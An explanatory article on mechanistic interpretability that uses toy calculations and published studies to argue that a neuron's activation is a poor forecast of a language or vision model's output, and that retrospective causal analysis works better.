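# Why a neuron's activation does not tell you what a model will output

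## How a neuron's activation reaches the output

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers where much of the arithmetic happens in small units called neurons. A neuron's activation is a single number, the value the neuron takes on a given input at a given point in the text. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all of these numbers. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs, relies heavily on such records.

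Forward prediction means stating what a model will output from an activation, before seeing the output. For example, if a neuron reliably takes a high value when the text concerns Paris, someone might predict from a high value that the model is about to write about Paris. Such predictions often fail because the activation is one term in a long calculation, and its effect on the output depends on the other terms. Retrospective inference starts with a known output and a record of the internal values, and works back to what caused the output. The way a transformer works makes this more reliable than forward prediction.

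### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of them. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a paper on teaching interpretability to newcomers, give the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model), and the layers revise that vector one after another. Every revision is an addition. A layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, usually abbreviated to MLP for "multilayer perceptron", and each block computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the vector after layer i as

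r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the attention block's addition and m(i) the MLP's.

This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, and that output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream itself does no processing. Layers are usually said to "read" from the stream and "write" to it, which here means only multiplying by a matrix and adding. Attention heads, the separate units inside an attention block, carry information from the streams of earlier tokens to those of later ones, while a neuron works within the stream of one token.

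A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, according to Elhage and colleagues, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Their contributions therefore have to overlap, and a later component that reads one of them will also pick up traces of others.

### What sets a neuron's value

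In the older, simpler design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero (the ReLU function), so its activation is never negative. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.666, which is positive, so the activation is also 0.666.

Many current models do something slightly different. Noam Shazeer proposed a family of gated layers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and one of them, SwiGLU, has since become a standard part of open models; *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among those that use it. A SwiGLU neuron has two vectors of input weights, a gate and a linear input, and multiplies two results together:

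activation = Swish(gate · x) × (input · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the residual stream at that token after a rescaling. Swish is a smoothed ReLU. Its output is close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is large and negative, and a little below zero when z is small and negative. So the gate mostly controls how strongly the neuron can activate, and the linear sum mostly controls the sign. If the gate sum is 3, a linear sum of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and a linear sum of −2 gives about −5.7. If the gate sum is −5, the linear sum hardly matters because the product stays near zero.

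The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed vector, its output vector, and adds the result to the residual stream. The activation can be positive or negative, so the same neuron may add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out. A report that a SwiGLU neuron "fired strongly" is therefore incomplete without the sign. The meaning of "activation" also varies. Lincroft and colleagues use it for the whole residual vector at a layer and token. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) defines a neuron as one coordinate of the vector that enters the MLP's last matrix, and a single neuron's activation is the value of that coordinate.

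### From the residual stream to a word

After the last layer the model rescales the final vector and compares it with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The comparison gives each token a score, its logit. A common form of rescaling, RMSNorm, divides the vector by σ, the root mean square of its entries. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, spell out the consequence. The final vector is a sum of everything the layers have added, so each logit is a sum as well, with one term per layer. A layer's output is in turn the sum of its neurons' outputs, which gives the share of a single neuron in the logit of some token:

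share = activation × (output vector · u) / σ,

where u is the stored vector for that token, with RMSNorm's fixed gains folded in. Even on this shortest route the neuron does not settle its effect alone, because σ depends on the whole final vector.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between two tokens' logits, called the margin, equals the difference between their log-probabilities and is measured in nats. The software around the model then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

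A neuron in an early layer can also affect the final scores indirectly, through all the later attention heads and neurons. Each of them takes the altered stream as input and may add something different to it as a result.

### Two tokens and two neurons

Suppose a model with no rescaling has a vocabulary of two tokens, X and Y, and outputs the one with the higher logit. One neuron's activation adds 0.5 to the logit of Y. If the rest of the model puts X at 1.0 and Y at 0.8, the neuron raises Y to 1.3 and changes the output from X to Y. If the rest of the model puts X at 4.0 instead, the neuron still raises Y from 0.8 to 1.3, but the output remains X. Someone who looked only at the output in the second case would conclude that the neuron had done nothing.

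The neuron moved the margin by 0.5 nats both times, but the original margins differed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* divides the change in the margin by the original margin, and the winner flips once this ratio passes 1. The ratio is 2.5 when X is at 1.0 and about 0.16 when X is at 4.0.

Now suppose that a second neuron, in a later layer, also reads the first neuron's output. Its activation is ReLU(c + 0.5 − 1.0), where c comes from the rest of the context, 0.5 comes from the first neuron, and 1.0 is a threshold. It subtracts 2 from Y's logit per unit of its activation. If c = 0, the sum is −0.5, so the second neuron stays at zero and doesn't change Y's logit. If c = 1.0, the second neuron's activation is 0.5, so it subtracts 1.0 from Y's logit, leaving 0.8 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.3. If the first neuron had been inactive, the second would have stayed at zero and Y's logit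 would have been 0.8. The first neuron has therefore lowered Y's logit, even though its activation and output vector are the same as before.

| Logit of X | c | Second neuron | Final logit of Y | Probability of Y, first neuron off | Probability of Y, first neuron on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 45% | 57% |
| 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 4% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 45% | 33% |

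The activation is identical in all three rows, so nobody could tell from it which row applies.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

Causal analysis has names for the quantities in the last row. The direct effect of a neuron is the change in the output that its own addition makes while every other component keeps its value: here +0.5 on the logit of Y. The total effect is the change when later components are free to respond, here −0.5. The difference, −1.0, is the indirect effect, which travels through the second neuron. (The parts add up so neatly because the example has no rescaling. In a real model they need not.)

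McGrath and colleagues show that applying the model's final step to a component's output alone, with σ held at its value from the run, gives the component's direct effect on the logits. This takes little compute, and it is the idea behind the logit lens, a popular technique that reads intermediate states as if they were final ones. Lee Sharkey and colleagues caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the technique cannot measure indirect effects, which can make up most of a component's total effect. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, removing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones. The effects of removing the last layers were almost entirely direct, as one would expect, since few layers follow them.

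*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias, uses the terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" differently. It starts from a change to the prompt and treats the neuron as an intermediate step between the prompt and the output. The indirect effect is the part of the prompt's influence that passes through the neuron, and the direct effect is the part that bypasses it.

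### Ablation, patching and steering

To measure such effects, researchers rerun a model and change something inside it. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its value to zero, to its average over many texts, or to the value it took on another text. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

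Patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value recorded in another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the internal values. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting some of the new values with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Patching is more selective than ablation because it changes only what differs between the two prompts. Removing a component disturbs everything it contributed, including the information that the sentence is in English and concerns a place.

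A single patch can still mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that is active only if A and B both are. If A and B are both off in the original run, patching in the "on" value of A leaves C off because B is still off, so A looks irrelevant. If both are on, patching in the "off" value of A turns C off, which makes A look indispensable.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common method, which takes the difference between the model's average internal states on two contrasting groups of examples and scales it up or down. Steering is also a good way to test how much context matters, because the experimenter can add exactly the same vector in many contexts.

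In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) ran a test of this sort on attention heads. Their prompts state which arrows exist between points A, B and C, then ask either whether a path leads from A through B to C or whether a direct arrow joins A to C. Only the instruction changes. In the model Falcon-H1-1.5B, pushing one head shifted a second head by −0.0145 per unit of push under the path instruction and by +0.001 under the direct-arrow instruction. The sign reversal is weak evidence by itself because the second figure is close to zero. But the first head's influence on a third head more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, with no change to the model's weights.

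*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) gives a formula for this dependence. For a small push along some direction, the change in the probability of a concept's words is approximately the product of three factors. Capacity is how strongly the remaining layers react to the push. Responsiveness is how much the current probabilities allow the probability of those words to change, and alignment is whether the resulting changes in the logits favour them. In the toy example, X at 4.0 is a case of low responsiveness and c = 1.0 is a case of negative alignment. Across four model families and 50 concepts, low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. When alignment was low, pushing towards a concept could suppress it. Shafran and Geva tested directions that stand for concepts, not the output vectors of single neurons, but the formula holds for any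 direction in the stream.

### What makes it fire, what it writes, what happens next

Much confusion about neurons comes from treating evidence about what makes a neuron fire as evidence about how it affects the output. Researchers often collect the inputs that make a neuron fire most strongly and look for a common theme. This shows what makes the neuron fire, though there may be more than one theme, since some neurons are polysemantic and fire for several seemingly unrelated things.

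What a neuron writes is separate from what it detects, and one can study it from the weights without running any text. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. Neurons in the early-middle layers tended to add more of the direction they detect, while those in later layers tended to remove it. A late neuron that fires when the stream favours "review" as the next word may well make "review" less likely. A label based only on its inputs, such as "the review neuron", would suggest the opposite.

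A neuron's effect on the output also depends on what the rest of the model does with the neuron's addition. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from neuroscience. A unit's receptive field is what it is sensitive to, and its projective field is its influence on later processing. Activations reflect only the receptive field. In the image classifier ResNet-50, where ReLU keeps every activation at zero or above, Melander and colleagues found both positive and negative contributions to the output, so a highly active unit can lower the output.

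This matters for automated labelling, in which a program describes each internal feature (a neuron or another direction in the model's internal space) from the inputs that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested such descriptions by steering the model with the features and found that they failed to capture how the features affect the output. Descriptions based on a feature's effect on the output captured this better, and combining the two kinds worked best overall.

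### Why looking back is easier

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) expresses a unit's effect on the output as a function of the unit's activation and the activation of everything else in the network up to that layer. Forward prediction from an activation uses only the first of these, so it can at best give an average over all the model states that might accompany that activation. In the toy example, this means guessing c and the logit of X. A forecaster who had both could calculate the output probabilities exactly, since the later layers follow fixed rules, but only by carrying out the rest of the model's computation.

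After the run, the missing argument is on record. McGrath and colleagues observe that causal analysis of a neural network has almost the opposite difficulties to causal analysis elsewhere, because the investigator knows every parameter, can read all the variables at once and can repeat the run with as many changes as needed. Suppose the record shows c at 1.0, the second neuron at 0.5 and Y at 0.3. If a rerun with the first neuron set to zero gives a Y of 0.8, the first neuron lowered Y by 0.5. If a rerun with the first neuron on and the second held at zero gives a Y of 1.3, that reduction came through the second neuron. The rescaling is also easier to handle, because σ is known after the run, so the investigator can split each logit exactly into the contributions of the separate components.

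Retrospective inference is also difficult, partly because the answer to "what would have happened without this neuron" depends on whether its activation is replaced with zero, an average or a value from another prompt. Later layers sometimes compensate for a removal, which makes the removed part look less important than it was. Models also have so many parameters, few of them with any obvious meaning, that it is hard to know where to look. The finding applies only to the run that produced it, so with c at zero, the same first neuron would have raised Y.

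## A vision neuron that responded to cat faces and car fronts

The best-known example of a neuron with an ambiguous activation is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that this neuron, labelled 4e:55, fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Cammarata has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence from InceptionV1 and that most neurons are far easier to understand than the field believed. The dispute is mainly about what makes neurons fire. Even if Cammarata is right, you still can't tell from a high activation of 4e:55 whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

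InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, an older design than the transformer. Each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image, and a ReLU sets any negative result to zero. The network has no residual stream, so a neuron can affect the final label only through the weights that connect it to the next layer.

### Several triggers, one number

To study high-level neurons like this one, Olah and colleagues mostly collected the photographs that made the neuron fire most strongly and used feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an artificial image to make the neuron fire more. Features appear in the finished image because they raised the activation. For 4e:55, the images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron was not responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share.

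Neuron 4e:55 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things, including cat faces and car fronts. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to dogs' heads facing either left or right. It takes input from two earlier pathways, one for each direction, which inhibit each other. This neuron also has two triggers, but "dog's head" describes both, whereas no single phrase seemed to describe the triggers of 4e:55.

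Suppose that cat faces cause 60% of a neuron's strong activations and car fronts cause the other 40%. A forecaster who says "cat" whenever the activation is strong will be wrong 40% of the time. Measuring the activation more precisely won't help if both triggers produce the same range of values. The network's later layers can distinguish the two more easily because they also receive the values of neurons that fire for wheels or fur.

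The weights are ambiguous too. Olah and colleagues point out that when two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single connection between them is effectively 25 connections, which nobody can consider separately. A large positive weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron might help the network recognise cats, while its effect on pictures of cars is a side effect that other weights cancel.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

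In a different part of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues thought they could see how training produces such a neuron. A neuron in layer 4c detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its receptive field with windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs, rather than stay in a single car neuron.

The network had a neuron for cars alone and then mixed its signal with others, so the mixing did not seem to come from an inability to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that the mixing, which they called superposition, saved neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, a later layer can distinguish them using the pattern across the whole group of neurons.

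Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do learn to store concepts this way. Their networks compress a list of concept strengths x into a shorter list h and then try to recover the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one concept, which Elhage and colleagues call a feature. The term b is a list of adjustable offsets. With three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is to space their directions 120 degrees apart, so that they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle.

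Suppose A points along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87), b is zero, and the two coordinates are two neurons that can take negative values. If only A is present, at strength 1, the neurons' values are 1 and 0. The dot product of (1, 0) with each direction is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the network recovers A perfectly.

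| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered A | Recovered B | Recovered C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron identifies a concept by itself. A value of −0.5 on neuron 1 fits B and C equally well, and a value of 0.87 on neuron 2 fits B alone or A and B together. The two values together distinguish all five rows.

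The drawback is interference. When A and B occur together, each comes back at half strength, and when all three occur together, they cancel out. This matters little if the concepts are rare. If each one is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 0.7% of inputs. When concepts are common, the interference outweighs the benefit of storing more of them, and the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained kept only the most important features. The ReLU is also necessary, because a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

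A space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A large network could therefore hold far more concepts than neurons, and most of its neurons would then be polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. A network can multiply two numbers x and y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4, which requires a neuron that responds to x + y. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would report a neuron with two separate triggers, even though the network has enough neurons to represent x and y separately.

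Much of the field nonetheless adopted superposition as a working assumption and stopped studying single neurons. Researchers usually turned instead to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of the original vision model and split some of its polysemantic neurons into features with narrower meanings.

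### Cammarata's re-reading

The superposition account of the car circuit requires some later neuron to recover the car from the right combination of "dog" neurons. Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination." The car circuit was also the only one of its kind that the team published, and he knows of none since.

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press summary of the essay, describes how Cammarata interprets these neurons. He thinks 4e:55 detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat activate it, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. In his view, the "dog" neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. A car seen from the front activates them, and they feed into later circuits for both cars and dogs.

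He blames the old visualisations for the error. ImageNet, the collection of photographs used to train InceptionV1, contains many cats and dogs. A program that generates images to maximise a neuron's activation tends to add whiskers and fur, even when the neuron mostly detects a shape. Cammarata's team kept the activation patterns of its artificial images closer to those of real photographs, and also examined what suppresses each neuron most. The V-shape account can also explain triggers that are neither cats nor cars, though the cat legs on the original list are harder to explain.

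Even a pure V-shape detector would be a poor guide to the label, because a high activation would indicate only that the image contains a V, which could belong to a fox, a flame, a cat or a car. Cammarata's account explains what the neuron's triggers have in common, but a forecaster still needs the other neurons to choose among them. The same is true of the "dog" neurons, whose signal feeds two competing classes.

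Leiphone also describes an experiment meant to force superposition. Cammarata cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they have too few neurons, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated things. Instead, each was interpretable but broader than before. For instance, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles. This is good evidence about early vision, but perhaps not a severe test of the theory, because the toy models predict superposition mainly for rare concepts, and curves are common in photographs.

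Other evidence comes from the later layers, where neurons had been hardest to interpret. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but added architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one car neuron where a larger network had many for different kinds of car.

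Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the neurons that still seem to have several triggers. During training, a neuron acquires new triggers that resemble its existing ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. Each step makes sense, but the neuron's response to "iy" would have given no reason to expect a later response to "do it yourself".

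### An audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's most quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. The audit counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", so a neuron with one job when positive and a different job when negative counts as two poles with one job each. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

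Earlier work found a much lower percentage. Cammarata says that in 2023 an automated project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing.

Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure varies with the layer, with what one counts as a single thing, and above all with how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly for MAGA hats and for people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Whether these are separate functions or marginal cases of one function is a matter of judgment, as is whether to count one idiom in two languages once or twice. When he examined smaller samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of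 neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

The tools can also report roles that a neuron doesn't have. One listed unrelated roles for the Titanic neuron, but many of those firings came where the next word was "boat". The tool missed the connection because it used only the preceding text as context. Cammarata says he would have left out an overall score, but early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. He asks readers to treat it as a broad indication.

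### Predicting when a neuron fires

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more formal tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, where Cammarata works. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many activations the model needs. On every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the remaining 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped the results into distinct computational roles, or "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal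 importance. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given a description and a passage of text, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire there, measured against random text. The descriptions could also be used to write passages that drove neurons to higher activations than they had reached anywhere in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

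The 95% measures how well the judge predicts an activation from a text, whereas forward prediction goes from the activation to the output. Random text is also an easy comparison. Most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so a judge can do well by noticing the general subject. It would be harder to tell a passage that activates the Colorado neuron from a similar passage about Utah.

Tigges and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to the output. They ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then inserted activations that a judge had simulated token by token from the neuron's description. For strong activations, the simulated values undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This is impressive, since the judge had only a short English description. But the judge supplied only the activation, and the real model computed the output from it.

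How well the descriptions hold up may also depend on the texts used to test them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes the standard that an explanation should tell us more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would. Correctly predicting that the Colorado neuron will fire on a paragraph about Denver does not obviously meet that standard.

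### Strong and weak firings

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If that holds generally, a forecaster could ignore weak activations and focus on strong ones, which are also the easiest to describe. An earlier study of vision models suggests otherwise.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in a test set. For each neuron, they ranked the images by its activation. On average, the top 0.2%, about 100 images, accounted for 1.5% of the neuron's total causal effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

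One neuron in the last group of layers responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who had studied only its top images would call it a snow neuron, and would misread every moderate activation produced by a husky-like dog on a lawn. The size of this neuron's activation does give some information about what triggered it, but the snow label would mislead someone trying to predict the model's output.

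The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. In ResNet-50, too, strong activations matter more than average ones. The top 0.2% of images account for seven to eight times their proportional share of the effect, and the top 10% for about three times theirs. The top 10%'s share of the effect also grows with depth, from 12% in the first layer to 39% in the last group. Oikarinen and Weng also find that the many weaker activations together still account for most of the effect.

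Part of the remaining gap may come from how each study totals the effects. Oikarinen and Weng remove one neuron at a time and sum the sizes of its effects, ignoring whether each one helped or hurt, so two small effects in opposite directions both add to the total. When Tigges and colleagues remove thousands of weak activations at once, opposite effects can cancel, and the loss reflects only the net effect. The networks also differ. ResNet-50 has no negative activations, and its figures rest on an average over a whole picture, while the language-model figures apply to single tokens. The 3% thresholds may not apply to vision models, and a weak activation may matter in a particular case even though weak activations have little effect on the average loss.

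### A smaller share of a larger number

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which have no router and use every neuron on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

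In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many on each token.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
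| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For forecasting, the number of activations involved is the more useful quantity. The largest Gemma 3 needs about 286,000 neuron activations to predict a single token nearly as well as it normally does. A person could understand one of those neurons perfectly and still know very little about their combined effect.

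inneratom-ai also qualifies the original figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the requirement down to 12%, which is still a small share.

The router sends similar tokens to the same expert, so an expert's neurons have a narrow range of inputs to respond to. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore seems to come from sorting the tokens. The Goodfire model may differ, since its routing depends much less on which token it is handling, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on it. The study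 also does not test Cammarata's 90%, which is a claim about meaning. Even if every neuron had a clear description, a model could still need hundreds of thousands of them per token.

### Crowding in the residual stream

Transformers could still have superposition even if each neuron responded to only one feature. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models near full capacity compress extra features into overlapping directions in the residual stream. Superposition is more necessary there because the stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it.

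She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference, and that using part of the network to correct the errors would probably not be worth the capacity. She also cites a Goodfire method that breaks a model's MLP weights into separate working parts. It finds fewer parts than there are neurons, but if the neurons were in superposition, we would expect more.

Even if every neuron had one clear trigger and added one clear concept to the stream, the model's output would still be hard to forecast, because later neurons would pick up traces of neighbouring concepts. Whether a trace is enough to activate one of those neurons depends on what else is in the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give some support to the assumption that each neuron adds one concept. They found two unrelated concepts added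 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, assume that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, depending on context, rather than treating the neurons as clean. But they agree with Linsefors that the stream is crowded. They argue that even if we had a perfect list of features, those features would have to pass through the stream's limited number of dimensions, which creates connections between unrelated features. Some of those connections are large enough to suggest a function, although the features they connect never occur together in ordinary text.

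## A language-model neuron that adds "John" to unrelated facts

Shone and Dunlap found that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to two unrelated answers. One is the name of John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the other is the name of the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron, based on texts that activate it, doesn't mention "John".

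Researchers looked for something that the triggers of InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron had in common. The two triggers of the "John" neuron share little except the word that comes next. Someone who studied only the neuron's inputs would probably call it polysemantic, even though it adds "John" in both cases. The tool that mislabelled Cammarata's Titanic neuron went wrong in a similar way, because it ignored the next word.

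Knowing that the neuron adds "John" helps predict the output more than knowing that it fires for passwords and Gospels, but it isn't enough. If the neuron also fired when a prompt asked who wrote the third Gospel, it would push the model towards the wrong answer. The model would still write "Luke" if the other neurons and attention heads pushed strongly enough towards that answer.

### Adding a name by subtracting a vector

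The neuron adds "John" when its activation, the product of its gate and linear terms, is negative. Shone and Dunlap report that the neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative. The neuron then adds −w to the residual stream, where w is its output vector.

For example, if the gate sum is 4 and the linear sum is −1.5, the activation is about −5.9. If the gate sum is −1 and the linear sum stays at −1.5, Swish turns the gate sum into about −0.27, and the activation is about +0.4. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so when the gate sum is negative, the linear sum would have to reach about −21 to produce an activation of +5.9. In practice, a neuron like this one has strong negative activations and weak positive ones.

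This makes the neuron easy to misread. Since −w points towards "John", a list of the tokens that w promotes would leave "John" out. It would be near the bottom of the ranking, among the tokens that w suppresses. A tool that collected only the texts with the highest activations would also miss the most important ones, because the neuron's strong activations are negative.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) lists both the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens for each direction it studies. It also approximates each direction as a sum of a few token directions with no negative weights. For the John neuron, one would have to apply this approximation to −w, because a sum without negative weights can't express "away from John".

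### From an output vector to a list of words

The simplest way to read a neuron's output vector is to compare it with the stored vector of every token in the vocabulary and sort the results. This takes one matrix multiplication and doesn't require running the model on any text. It is the logit lens applied to a weight instead of an internal state, so it estimates only the neuron's direct effect.

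Leaving out indirect effects may not matter much for the John neuron, because it is in layer 28 of a 32-layer model. For a neuron in layer 5, the projection may be a list of unrelated word fragments, and even a clear list may not match the neuron's eventual effect.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the later layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry gives how far one coordinate of the final residual stream moves per unit of change in one coordinate at an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues compute this table for a thousand prompts that resemble the model's training text, and average:

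J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t.

The score of a token for an output vector w is then u · (Jw), where u is the token's stored vector. Replacing J with the identity matrix, which leaves w unchanged, gives the ordinary vocabulary projection. Because t′ may come after t, the J-lens also counts effects on later words. "John" can therefore score high for a neuron that makes the model likely to mention John three sentences from now, even if the neuron has no effect on the next token.

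Gurnee and colleagues report that the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but the J-lens also recovers meaningful words in layers where the logit lens doesn't. In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens is noisy too. The tuned lens, an older alternative, uses a map trained for each layer to match the model's final output. They found that it tends to show the final answer early instead of the intermediate steps.

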